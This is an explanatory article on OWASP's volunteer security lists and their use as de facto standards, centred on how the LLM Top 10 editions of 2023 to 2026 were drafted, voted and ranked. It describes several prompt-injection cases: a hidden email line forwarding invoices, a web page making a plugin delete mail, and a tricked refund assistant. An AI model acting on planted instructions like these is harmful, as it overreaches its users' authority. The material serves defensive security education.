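# OWASP's volunteer-written security guidance for generative AI and its use as a de facto standard

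## What OWASP is and how its lists came to be treated as standards

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation in the United States whose volunteers write free guidance and tools for making software secure. OWASP reports more than 250 local chapters and 275 active projects, and its *Our Mission* lists over 4,000 volunteers a year. An elected board governs the foundation, and anyone may join a project or use what it publishes. Since 2023, some volunteers have written lists of the main security risks of applications built on AI language models. Vendors, auditors and government agencies now cite those lists much as they would cite an official standard, although no official body issued them. OWASP's first list, on ordinary web applications, gained the same standing about twenty years earlier.

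An OWASP Top 10 list is a short document that ranks ten kinds of security risk. Each entry has a number, a name and a description of how the attack works, usually with example scenarios and advice on prevention. Volunteers revise the lists every few years. The web list has had editions in 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

### Kinds of standard and who makes them

A formal standards body adopts documents through set procedures for drafting, comment and voting. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, are national standards institutes that vote on each text. A de facto standard is a document that people follow and cite as a standard even though no formal standards body or law made it one. Adobe's PDF file format was a de facto standard for about fifteen years before ISO adopted it in 2008.

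Groups that write standards also differ in whom they admit. An open volunteer community, such as Wikipedia, lets anyone contribute without paying. A pay-to-join consortium charges a fee for membership or for a seat on its decision-making body. For example, companies pay every year for a full vote in the Unicode Consortium, which assigns the codes that computers use for letters and emoji. Either kind of group can produce a de facto standard.

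### Language models, prompt injection and agents

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as a single stream of text.

Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this single stream. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward all invoices to a stranger. The model has no fully reliable way to distinguish that line from the user's instructions, so it may comply.

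An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mail account or a web browser, that it uses to carry out a task in several steps. These tools let the same attack do more harm. An assistant that can only write summaries will at worst produce a bad summary of that inbox, but an agent that can send mail may forward the invoices.

### The web list of 2003

Mark Curphey announced OWASP on a mailing list on 24 September 2001, in a message that OWASP has archived. A subscriber had suggested a project to define an industry standard method for testing web applications, and the discussion had widened it to cover design, development and deployment as well. Curphey expected security vendors to base products on the results and customers to test their applications against them. OWASP therefore aimed to set standards before it published any of its lists. The foundation dates its launch to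 1 December 2001 and became a legal entity in April 2004.

The first edition of the Top 10 came out in January 2003. Some accounts date it to 2001, probably because they confuse its release with the founding of OWASP that year. Jeff Williams posted the press release to a mailing list late on Sunday 12 January, with a note that it would go out at ten the next morning (*OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, 2003). Williams was chief executive of Aspect Security, a company that sold web application security services. Williams and Wichers later acknowledged in *OWASP Top 10* (2010) that the company had initiated and led the list. According to SecurityWeek, the list's first four entries were unvalidated parameters, broken access control, broken account and session management, and cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's script to another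 visitor's browser.

In the press release, Steve Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that catalogues software flaws, already saw a use for the list beyond teaching. He pointed out that customers could now ask vendors to follow "a minimum set of expectations" and could identify those who fell short.

The endorsements OWASP gathered for the 2004 edition went further. Howard Beales, who ran the consumer protection bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an industry committee in December 2003 that the internet would be "significantly safer" if every company removed the flaws on the list. Lisa Gallagher of URAC, a healthcare accreditation organisation, warned that healthcare organisations whose applications had these flaws might struggle to comply with federal privacy rules. Williams, the project leader, recommended "immediately adopting the Top Ten as a minimum standard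 for web application security".

By the 2007 edition, the project's leaders had changed their view of the list, or at least how they described it. In *Top 10 2007*, Van der Stock, Williams and Wichers (2007) called it "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard". They asked readers not to adopt it as policy "without talking to us first", because by their count at least 300 issues affected the security of a web application, and a much longer book, the OWASP Development Guide, covered them. By then the payment card industry had already been citing OWASP for more than two years.

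### How the payment card industry took it up

Businesses that handle card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), even though no government backed it. The standard grew out of a joint effort by Visa and MasterCard, and version 1.0, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), is dated 15 December 2004. According to Visa's *Security Standards*, ownership passed in September 2006 to the PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies, while Visa continued to manage enforcement.

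OWASP and Visa were in contact while Visa was drafting the standard. In *PCI*, a mailing list message, Andrew van der Stock (2005) recalled seeing the draft in 2004 when discussing the credit card section of OWASP's Guide with Visa. He also mentioned that the finished standard refers to the OWASP Top 10. The message does not make clear whether those conversations led Visa to name OWASP.

Later versions of PCI DSS are worded more loosely than the common claim that it "requires the OWASP Top 10". *Application Security* (2007), a blog post from July of that year, quotes clause 6.5, then in force, which required companies that wrote web applications to work from secure coding guidelines "such as the Open Web Application Security Project guidelines". That sentence gives OWASP's guidelines as an example and does not name the Top 10. But the first four items in the list of flaws that follows it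 match the first four entries of OWASP's 2003 list, in the same order and with small changes of wording.

The borrowing is clearer in a companion standard for payment software, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Payment Application Data Security Standard and Audit Procedures* (2008). Requirement 5.2 cites the "Open Web Application Security Project Guide", OWASP's long book, but the ten flaws listed under it are the entries of the 2007 Top 10, in the same order. Assessors had to run penetration tests (simulated attacks) that tried to exploit each flaw. They recorded every requirement as "In Place" or "Not in Place", and the Council told them not to submit a report while any item remained "Not in Place". The 2007 list had in effect become a pass-or-fail test for web payment software, about a year after OWASP had asked readers not to treat it as a standard.

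Later versions were tied less closely to OWASP. Clause 6.5 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2013) has its own list of flaws, with a note that when industry best practices change, "the current best practices must be used". The OWASP Guide is one of three examples it gives of where to find them. Read literally, the note let volunteers change what merchants had to do by revising an OWASP text, without any decision by the Council.

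Requirement 6.2.4 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) lists classes of attack in the Council's own terms and does not mention OWASP, which the corresponding requirement in an earlier version cited as an example. This part of the standard now mentions OWASP only in the explanatory column beside neighbouring requirements, where it suggests two OWASP documents: a guide to code review and a method for rating risks.

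### Other contracts, tests and rules

The Top 10 also came to be used as a standard outside card payments. On a project page from about 2016, OWASP said that Microsoft measured its secure development process against the list and that the US National Security Agency used it in guidance for developers. MITRE arranged part of its catalogue of software weaknesses around the list, for example in *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2007)*. SecurityWeek reports that public procurement contracts have used the Top 10 as an acceptance test, which a supplier's software must pass before the contract is fulfilled.

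Governments have also written OWASP's lists into rules. In a template for secure coding standards, Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority states that mitigations to the risks on OWASP's API Top 10 "must be implemented for critical systems and applications". The API Top 10 is a sister list on the interfaces through which programs exchange data. An organisation that adopts the template makes this volunteer-written list compulsory for its own critical systems and applications.

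In an interview with Pivot Point Security (2020), van der Stock attributed this to the list being approachable. It is in theory only ten things, so people conclude that those ten things are all they need to do. That explanation seems right but incomplete. Contract clauses also have to be short, and "free of the OWASP Top 10" is a short way to state a security requirement.

### What OWASP advises

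An awareness document tells readers which risks matter but, unlike a verification standard, does not set requirements that a tester could mark as met or not met. In its advice on using the web list as a standard, OWASP calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document", while conceding that organisations have treated it as a de facto standard since 2003. It advises anyone who still wants to code or test by the list to regard it as "the bare minimum".

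OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard, or ASVS. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates the standard's first version to 2008 and version 5.0.0 to May 2025, and describes its contents as concrete requirements that teams can use in code review, testing and procurement. OWASP considers the Top 10 suitable for awareness and entry-level training, but only a bare minimum for code review, penetration testing and security tools. It recommends ASVS for those three uses.

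No tool can detect or block everything on the 2021 list. Most forms of testing cannot detect "Insecure Design", which is one of the entries. Another entry covers logging and monitoring, and to judge whether those work, an assessor has to interview staff and look at how they handled real incidents. OWASP discourages vendors from claiming full coverage "because it's simply untrue".

*OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by NVISO, a security firm that carries out penetration tests, observes that the categories have grown broader with each edition, and that half of them now cover more than 30 of the weakness types in MITRE's catalogue. A customer who orders a test "according to the Top 10" therefore tells the tester very little about what to do, and NVISO advises against ordering one that way.

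OWASP has been inconsistent about whether the Top 10 is a standard. OWASP (2017) wrote that the list "has become the de facto application security standard" and that the team had made it testable to help organisations adopt it, but still directed readers who needed "a true standard" to ASVS. On the current project page, OWASP calls the list both "the reference standard" for web application risks and "a standard awareness document". These statements could support either a buyer who put the Top 10 into a contract or a supplier who objected.

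### One risk written both ways

Injection, which has been on the web list from early on, illustrates the difference. Suppose an online shop builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a customer types into the search box. An attacker can type a fragment of database code instead of a product name, and the database executes it. In the 2007 list, Van der Stock and colleagues describe the general case, in which user input reaches an interpreter, the component that executes commands, as part of a command or query and makes it do something the developer never intended. This description tells developers what to worry about, but an assessor cannot use it to pass or fail anyone.

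The 2013 card standard includes a requirement to address the same risk. Under 6.5.1, the assessor examines the company's development policies and interviews its staff to verify that developers check input, so that it cannot change the meaning of a command, and use parameterised queries. A parameterised query sends the command and the customer's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command. The PCI Security Standards Council wrote this test itself, but explained the requirement by reprinting OWASP's description almost word for word in a "Guidance" column beside it.

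The Council could write that test because database injection has a known remedy, the parameterised query. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy because the model takes in instructions and data together, so an entry on it is harder to turn into something an assessor can check.

### The generative AI documents

The volunteers who write OWASP's AI lists work as the GenAI Security Project, which was called the OWASP Top 10 for LLM project until March 2025. A separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, contributes material on AI security to formal standards.

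| Edition or date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 edition | OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications (LLM Top 10) | Ten risks of applications built on language models |
| 2025 edition | LLM Top 10 | Revised list |
| December 2025 | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (Agentic Top 10) | Ten risks of AI systems that act through tools |
| 2026 edition | LLM Top 10 | Revised list |

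## The first list, written in about three months in 2023

Steve Wilson wrote version 0.1 of the LLM Top 10 alone over a weekend in the spring of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in software. He had spent most of his career on databases, operating systems and cloud services, and had worked in security for only two and a half years. ChatGPT was about six months old, and developers were already building language models into their products.

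### A draft written mostly by ChatGPT

In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later O'Reilly book on securing language models, Wilson explains how he made the draft. He had found plenty of research on AI security in general, but very little organised work on language models. He collected the existing papers and blog posts on them and used ChatGPT to summarise these. Then he gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web Top 10 as examples and asked it to draft a list for language models in a similar format.

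Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, the author of the first web list and by then chief technology officer at Contrast Security, without mentioning that a machine had written most of it. Around the start of June, Wilson recalled in The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs* that Williams thought it better than most first attempts at a Top 10 and told him to propose it to OWASP. On the podcast, Wilson said only that he had done "a bunch of research" and written the list for fun.

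Williams's approval is weak evidence that the draft was sound, because he was judging a colleague's first attempt and did not know how Wilson had produced it. But his approval was enough to start a project, and the volunteers who joined replaced about half of the entries.

### From announcement to version 1.0

OWASP opened a public repository for the project on 16 May 2023, and OWASP (2023) announced it a week later. The group gave itself eight weeks to finish. Wilson told the podcast that the technology was moving so fast that a list planned for the following year would describe a field that had changed entirely. Version 1.0 came out ten weeks after the announcement, about two weeks late. Including Wilson's earlier research, the work took roughly three months.

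| Date in 2023 | Step | Reported size of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May | Announcement of the project | |
| Early June | Second week of the eight-week plan | 260 members |
| 1 July | Version 0.5, a preview | Over 370 members, over 100 of them active |
| July | Version 0.9, the release candidate | Over 440 members, over 125 active |
| 1 August | Version 1.0 | Over 400 members, over 100 active |
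| 16 October | Version 1.1 | Nearly 500 members, over 125 active |

The post announcing version 0.5 on OWASP's website contradicts this sequence, because it is dated 4 May, almost three weeks before OWASP announced the project. The date must be wrong, since OWASP writes in the same post that it announced the project "just five weeks ago", which would put the post at the end of June. Every entry in version 0.5 is also marked "First Published: July 1st, 2023", and *Top 10 AI Security Risks According to OWASP*, which the security company Trend Micro published that summer, gives the same date. The post looks like a copy of one that first appeared on LinkedIn, so someone may have entered the wrong date when moving it.

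The US health department cited version 0.5 of the list in a July 2023 advisory, while OWASP was still calling the draft a preview.

### Who took part

The membership figures differ mostly because the group kept growing. They are a poor guide to how many people wrote the list, because anyone could join the project's channel on Slack, a messaging service, and Wilson invited podcast listeners to "hang out and lurk" if they preferred. About 170 of the first 260 members attended the opening video call. In version 0.5, OWASP (2023) claims more than 100 active contributors but credits 59 people by name. Infosecurity Magazine puts the core team at 15.

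Most of the people credited in version 0.5 worked for companies, including Google, Amazon's cloud division, IBM, Cisco, the language model developer Cohere and many security firms. A few universities were also represented. OpenAI was not, although many of the list's examples concern ChatGPT. The entry on prompt injection cites early work by one contributor, Kai Greshake, on hiding instructions in documents and web pages.

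Security vendors had a commercial reason to want such a list, whatever it contained. In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, recorded in August, Wilson said that every toolmaker, including Contrast, tells customers it helps with the OWASP Top 10. Before the LLM list came out, there was no AI list they could make that claim about.

### How the group chose ten risks

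OWASP says in version 1.1 that members brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats, and cut these to ten through several rounds of voting. Infosecurity Magazine reports "over 45" proposals. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from duplicates or from proposals that nobody wrote up.

Individual members drafted the proposals. Version 0.5, for example, links to a file on insecure plugins in the project's repository. The file name includes the name of John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos and a member of the core group. Readers can therefore trace part of the drafting, but the voting is harder to follow because OWASP's (2023) account of how it made the list omits the number of rounds, the tallies and who could vote.

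After the voting, a sub-team examined each entry. OWASP (2023) states in version 0.9 that every sub-team had at least 12 experts. But Gavin Klondike, a security consultant on the core team, told the podcast that he had written the top two entries "with a couple other people".

OWASP published version 0.5 as a preview and asked the public for feedback, then issued version 0.9 as the "final call". Between the two drafts, the group merged two entries into one and added another that had narrowly missed version 0.5.

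The review also changed the advice on prompt injection. In version 0.5, OWASP recommended "robust input validation" to filter out malicious prompts. That is the usual defence against older injection attacks, but it works poorly on ordinary language, where a harmful request can be worded in endless ways. In version 0.9, OWASP replaced this recommendation with a note that no fully reliable way exists to prevent the attack within the model, followed by measures that limit the damage, such as asking the user to approve sensitive actions. This change is the best evidence that the review improved the text. Wilson had hoped that someone in the group would know a definitive fix, but by early June he had found that even members with years of AI security experience did not.

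### The draft and version 1.0 side by side

ReversingLabs, a software security company, published the ten items of the draft in June. The table shows where each one went.

| Draft 0.1 | What the group did | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injections | Kept | 1. Prompt Injection |
| 2. Data leakage | Kept and renamed | 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 3. Inadequate sandboxing | Dropped | |
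| 4. Unauthorized code execution | Replaced by a new entry on the cause | 2. Insecure Output Handling |
| 5. SSRF vulnerabilities | Replaced by the same new entry | 2. Insecure Output Handling |
| 6. Overreliance on LLM-generated content | Kept | 9. Overreliance |
| 7. Inadequate AI alignment | Dropped | |
| 8. Insufficient access controls | Merged into a new entry | 7. Insecure Plugin Design |
| 9. Improper error handling | Dropped | |
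| 10. Training data poisoning | Kept | 3. Training Data Poisoning |
| | Added | 4. Model Denial of Service |
| | Added | 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| | Added | 8. Excessive Agency |
| | Added | 10. Model Theft |

Four items from the draft survived as separate entries. A fifth, on access controls, became "Permission Issues" in version 0.5, and the group then merged it with an entry on plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to other services. This count fits OWASP's statement that version 0.5 kept half of the original entries.

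Much of the draft resembled OWASP's older lists, as one would expect from a program given entries from the web list as examples. ReversingLabs noticed the similarity in data leakage, access controls and server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attack that makes a server send requests to systems the attacker cannot reach directly.

The group's most useful change was to replace two of these familiar items from the draft, code execution and SSRF, with the fault that can lead to both. Version 1.0 calls this fault Insecure Output Handling. An application that passes a model's output straight to another program may let an attacker run code, forge requests or plant a script in someone's browser. Klondike gave a real example from LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other software. LangChain fed the model's output directly into a component that executes Python code, so a user could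 ask the model for a harmful command and the server would run it. A developer can prevent both code execution and SSRF by checking the output before using it.

Dropping "Inadequate AI alignment" shows a similar preference for things that developers control. The draft defined it as a mismatch between a model's objectives and its intended use. A developer who rents a model from OpenAI can do little about that. Excessive Agency covers some of the same harm but focuses on what the developer can change. In one scenario in version 0.5, a customer service assistant is told to refund no more than one month's fee, but a customer tricks it into refunding 100 years of fees. OWASP advises building the limit into the payment system, where no prompt can change it.

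Events prompted other additions. OpenAI released its plugin system while the group was at work, and according to Wilson, plugins were quickly added to the list because people found real exploits. The supply chain entry covers outside components, including models that developers download. Wilson mentioned recent cases in which attackers had taken over the accounts of well-known organisations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and uploaded tampered versions. Model Theft, which had narrowly missed the list earlier, was added in version 0.9. It includes copying a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers.

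### Ranking without incident data

The group ranked the entries by judgement. Wilson told the podcast that it had used "a lot of spreadsheets" and many votes, and that prompt injection came first because it was the most exploitable weakness at the time. Sotiropoulos gave Infosecurity Magazine a somewhat different reason, that developers will face prompt injection with any model, however they use it. He said Insecure Plugin Design ranks lower because it concerns only applications with plugins.

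Ranking by either criterion gives the same first place but a different order below it. If exploitability had decided the order, plugins would probably have ranked above seventh, since Wilson described them as one of the least controlled areas, with working attacks already public. He also said the group had seen some of the most activity around overreliance, which came ninth. About two weeks after version 1.0 appeared, Klondike expected the supply chain entry to rise from fifth to second or third in the next edition. He had just described a conference talk from the previous weekend on how easily an attacker could pose as a well-known company on Hugging Face.

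The order also settled early. Seven entries have the same position in version 1.0 as in version 0.5, which came out less than six weeks after the announcement. The later review changed the wording and which entries made the list, but had little effect on their rank.

The group knew it lacked data. Wilson told ReversingLabs he expected later editions to use more evidence from real breaches and vulnerabilities, as other OWASP lists already did. OWASP (2023) reported in September that a volunteer was leading work on how to gather such data for version 2.0, and the project has since changed its ranking method. For the 2023 edition, the case for putting prompt injection first is strong, but ranking fourth rather than, say, seventh is very weak evidence that a risk causes more harm.

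### Flaws, outcomes and habits on one list

The ten entries describe several kinds of problem. Insecure Output Handling is a flaw in an application's code, while Training Data Poisoning is an attack. Sensitive Information Disclosure is an outcome with several possible causes, as Klondike acknowledged when he described the group's argument over the entry's name. Overreliance is largely a habit of a model's users.

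As a result, a single incident can fall under several entries. Klondike described an attack on a ChatGPT plugin from Zapier, a service that links applications. A user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete the user's email. ChatGPT passed the instruction to the plugin, which deleted the messages without asking. Zapier later added a confirmation step.

The hidden instruction is a case of Prompt Injection. The plugin treated a request from the model as if the user had made it, which is Insecure Plugin Design. An assistant that can delete mail without approval has Excessive Agency. Anyone ranking the entries by number of incidents would have to pick one of the three or count the same attack three times. The overlap matters less to a developer, because each entry suggests a different place to stop the attack.

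In early June, Wilson said that one of the hottest debates in the group was over what counts as a vulnerability, since several items in the draft involved more "human factors" than items on an OWASP list usually do. He had begun to describe many of these items as matters of AI safety rather than AI security. The group's charter allowed for both, stating that its purpose was to identify the top "security and safety issues" for developers.

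Excessive Agency divided the group most. According to Wilson, some members argued that it was not a security problem, and others that it was the biggest one on the list. The second camp had the better case. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs, and the entry applies that rule to language models.

Overreliance is harder to defend as a security entry. OWASP called it "a security vulnerability" in version 0.5, but none of the three "attack scenarios" given there involves an attacker. In one, a news organisation publishes an article containing a model's errors. Chris Hughes of Aquia, a security company, considered overreliance one of the most pertinent risks on the draft list, though not necessarily a direct technical vulnerability. Rich Harang, who had contributed to the 2023 list, objected to the next edition's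 entry on misinformation in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He agreed that developers need to know about the problem but did not think it belonged on a list of security risks.

Wilson's best argument for the entry was that language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. Attackers had noticed which names models tend to invent and had published malicious packages under them, so a programmer who trusted a model's suggestion could install one. OWASP included a scenario of this kind in version 1.0 (2023). The scenario justifies an entry on unchecked output in software development, but the published entry is much wider and also covers misinformation and legal trouble.

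Wilson also gave a more general reason when Infosecurity Magazine remarked that Excessive Agency and Overreliance can sound more like psychological biases than technical flaws. He argued that they become relevant threats because language models are built on human language. This explains why the group looked beyond code, but it does not help decide which human failings belong on the list.

### The corrections in version 1.1

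The haste led to errors in version 0.5. The entry on training data poisoning still refers to "Inadequate Sandboxing" as number three on the list, its place in Wilson's draft, although the group had already dropped it. The same entry warns that poisoned data can lead users to "unbiased opinions", clearly a mistake for "biased opinions".

Ads Dawson of Cohere led the revision that became version 1.1. Volunteers first corrected spelling, grammar and inconsistencies, then worked on amendments that anyone could propose through the public repository. The group dealt with 35 suggestions in all, according to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), and added a diagram showing where each risk arises in a typical application.

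Some of the changes distinguished entries more clearly. Until version 0.9, OWASP defined Insecure Output Handling as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", which made the second entry a special case of the first. Version 1.1 defines it as a failure to check a model's output before passing it to other components. It also separates the entry from Overreliance, which concerns relying too much on the output being accurate and appropriate.

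The ten entries and their order stayed the same. During the revision in September, Jason Ross, who was in charge of style, asked members whether to call them the top 10 "vulnerabilities" or "risks". Version 1.1 still describes them as the ten most critical vulnerabilities, while the project's repository calls them security risks.

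## How the ranking was made in 2025 and 2026

The group had hoped to base its next list on evidence from real attacks, but the 2025 edition, like the first, relied on the judgement of the people who took part. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

### The 2025 edition

The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. Volunteers had proposed 34 new candidates, and voting opened in June. Eight of the ten entries from 2023 remained, several under broader names. Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning, and Overreliance became Misinformation. Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption, which also covered the copying of models, previously a separate entry called Model Theft. Insecure Plugin Design was dropped, and the advice to limit what plugins may do now appeared under Excessive Agency.

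Two new entries filled the gaps. System Prompt Leakage concerns the standing instructions that a developer sends to the model with every request, which users can often get the model to reveal. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Such applications store each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that they can search by meaning. An attacker may plant a false passage in the store or retrieve one that belongs to another customer.

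The order also changed considerably. Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth to second. Supply Chain rose from fifth to third, as Gavin Klondike had predicted in August 2023. Denial of service, now part of a broader category, fell from fourth to last. Neither edition was based on incident data, so these moves show only that opinion had changed or that different people had voted.

### Harang's objections

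Rich Harang, who did not contribute to this edition, reviewed the new list entry by entry in January 2025. He approved of the entries on prompt injection and output handling, and considered the prompt injection entry the most important one to get right. He also liked the advice under Excessive Agency, although he would have called the entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege".

Many of Harang's objections concern remedies that do not fit the risk they are listed under. For Sensitive Information Disclosure, for example, OWASP recommended homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. This protects a user's questions from whoever runs the server but does nothing against the threat the entry described, which was a user who types in prompts and reads the answers. Under Data and Model Poisoning, OWASP advised developers to keep track of versions of their training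 data but not to restrict who can change it, which Harang thought the most important measure. Without that restriction, someone who contaminated the data can do so again after it is cleaned.

Harang also found the boundaries between entries unclear. He saw no adequate distinction between "Supply Chain" and "Data and Model Poisoning". One scenario under "Supply Chain" involved recovering other users' data from the memory of a graphics chip, which is a leak and belongs under "Sensitive Information Disclosure". He thought "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" could be split among three other entries.

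He stressed that this was one reader's opinion, and he still considered the list a net good. But most of his points can be checked against the text of the entries, and his point about encryption is clearly right. The unclear boundaries became a bigger problem in 2026, when the project had to sort thousands of incidents into these categories.

The 2026 edition moved towards Harang's position on one point. He had argued that the name System Prompt Leakage was misleading because the real danger is that developers rely on the prompt staying secret. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing tools, the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and also covers descriptions of the model's tools and any policy text the application retrieves. OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover all of this material.

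Elsewhere, the project kept what Harang had criticised. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses has the same scope as before, and Unbounded Consumption still combines runaway costs with the copying of models. Misinformation, which Harang did not think belonged on a list of security risks, moved up the ranking. It is unclear whether the project took its position on hidden prompts in response to him or came to the same view independently.

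### The order in 2026

OWASP (2026) put the new edition on its website on 3 August 2026 and reported in a later press release that it had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. A contributor to a Taiwanese technology site who writes as Eric checked the official pages on 5 and 12 August. Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) describes a cover dated 4 August and a publication date that OWASP later changed to "to be determined". On both days, the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. Most entries had changed number, so a citation of "LLM03" that week without a year could have referred to either of two risks.

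The table gives the order in all three editions. The 2023 column shows the closest predecessor of each entry.

| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
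| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (2025: System Prompt Leakage) | New in 2025 | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | New in 2025 | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

Unbounded Consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth. Excessive Agency rose three, from sixth to third, though Invicti calls its rise the biggest on the list. Improper Output Handling moved the most, falling five places.

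Eight entries have a new number, but only Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation and Improper Output Handling changed places relative to the rest. The other six are in the same order as in 2025. Supply Chain, for instance, is fourth only because Excessive Agency moved above it.

The usual explanation for the rise of Excessive Agency is that developers now build agents where they used to build chatbots. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, which sells password management software, told ReversingLabs that most early applications were simple chat interfaces, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and access to files had become the norm. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, supports this by comparing the texts. The project added little to the entry on Excessive Agency, so the risk OWASP had already described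 appears to be occurring now in practice. Most of the new material on agents went into the entry on prompt injection. In one example there, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or an issue tracker, and an assistant that reads it acts with the privileges of the employee it works for.

Unbounded Consumption rose in the ranking after the project rewrote the entry to focus on cost. An attacker can send one cheap request that makes a model reason at length, call other services and retry failed steps. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, which sells AI security tools, said one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. A limit on the number of requests therefore no longer protects the owner's budget, and OWASP also recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs.

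Improper Output Handling fell five places to last, even though its scope grew to include chat windows that automatically load any image or link in a model's answer. An attacker who gets the model to write a link containing private data receives that data as soon as the window loads the link. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent, and Invicti gives the same reason. That may be right, but the ranking alone can't confirm it, because an entry can fall five places whether its risk grew, stayed the same or shrank. One of the entries that overtook it, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, did not change in scope and fell a place itself.

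Output handling's last place in the ranking is also a poor reason for developers to leave it until the end. A single check on the model's output prevents several kinds of attack, and few other entries are as easy to fix.

Unbounded Consumption went from fourth to tenth to sixth in three editions. Some of that movement reflects changes in what the entry covers, but swings this large suggest that the method does not produce very stable rankings in the middle of the list.

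### What the project counted

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers to categorize, and the other 1,075 were not used in the ranking.

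OWASP and most reports loosely call all of these records "incidents". A vulnerability database lists reported flaws, whether or not anyone exploited them, while a database of AI harms lists events, many of which involve no attacker. If both kinds of record count equally, a flaw that a researcher found in a laboratory weighs as much as a court filing that cites cases a chatbot invented. A larger share of records from the harm database would therefore push Misinformation up the ranking, and a larger share from the vulnerability databases would favour flaws in code.

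Both kinds of database are also incomplete. Vulnerability databases mainly cover products that other people install, who need to know when to update. A bank that finds a vulnerability in its own chatbot can fix it on its own servers without telling anyone. Many prompt injection attacks target such applications. Data leaks are harder to conceal because privacy laws in many countries require companies to report them. These differences in reporting alone could put Sensitive Information Disclosure high in the record and prompt injection low.

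The classifiers will have made mistakes as well. A 5% error rate would put about 332 of the 6,639 records in the wrong category, which is more than half the average of about 600 records for each of the eleven categories. Random errors would partly cancel out, but errors in one direction would not. If the classifiers tended to file injection attacks under the data leaks that resulted, they would lower the injection entry and raise the data leak entry.

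This kind of mistake is likely because the entries overlap. If an attacker plants text in a support ticket and an assistant acts on it with an employee's privileges, the incident is both prompt injection and excessive agency, but a classifier that gives each record one label can count it as only one of them. Harang had trouble telling some of the 2025 entries apart even with the full text, and a program reading a short database record has less information. The project could measure the problem by having several people label a random sample of the records by hand and publishing how often they agreed with one another and with the classifiers.

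OWASP acknowledges the overlap in a diagram that Eric describes, which arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways an attacker gets in, the middle ring holds conditions that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the resulting harm. Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Improper Output Handling are in the middle ring, with dashed outlines to show that each can also belong in another. A ranked list doesn't show this structure, and it ranks methods of entry against the harms that result from them.

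Eric also compared the remedies. By his count, six of the ten entries call for much the same three measures: giving the model few permissions, enforcing access rules outside it, and checking its output before using it. Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning mostly require other measures, because the damage can happen before any user sends a request. Unbounded Consumption mainly requires limits on spending, and Misinformation requires someone or something to verify the answers. A developer could plan work more easily from this grouping than from the ranks.

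### How the votes and the records were combined

The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they favoured the vote because the list is a product of consensus and because one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of practitioners. This caution is reasonable given the weaknesses of the data. The leaders added that the record's one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the record differ widely.

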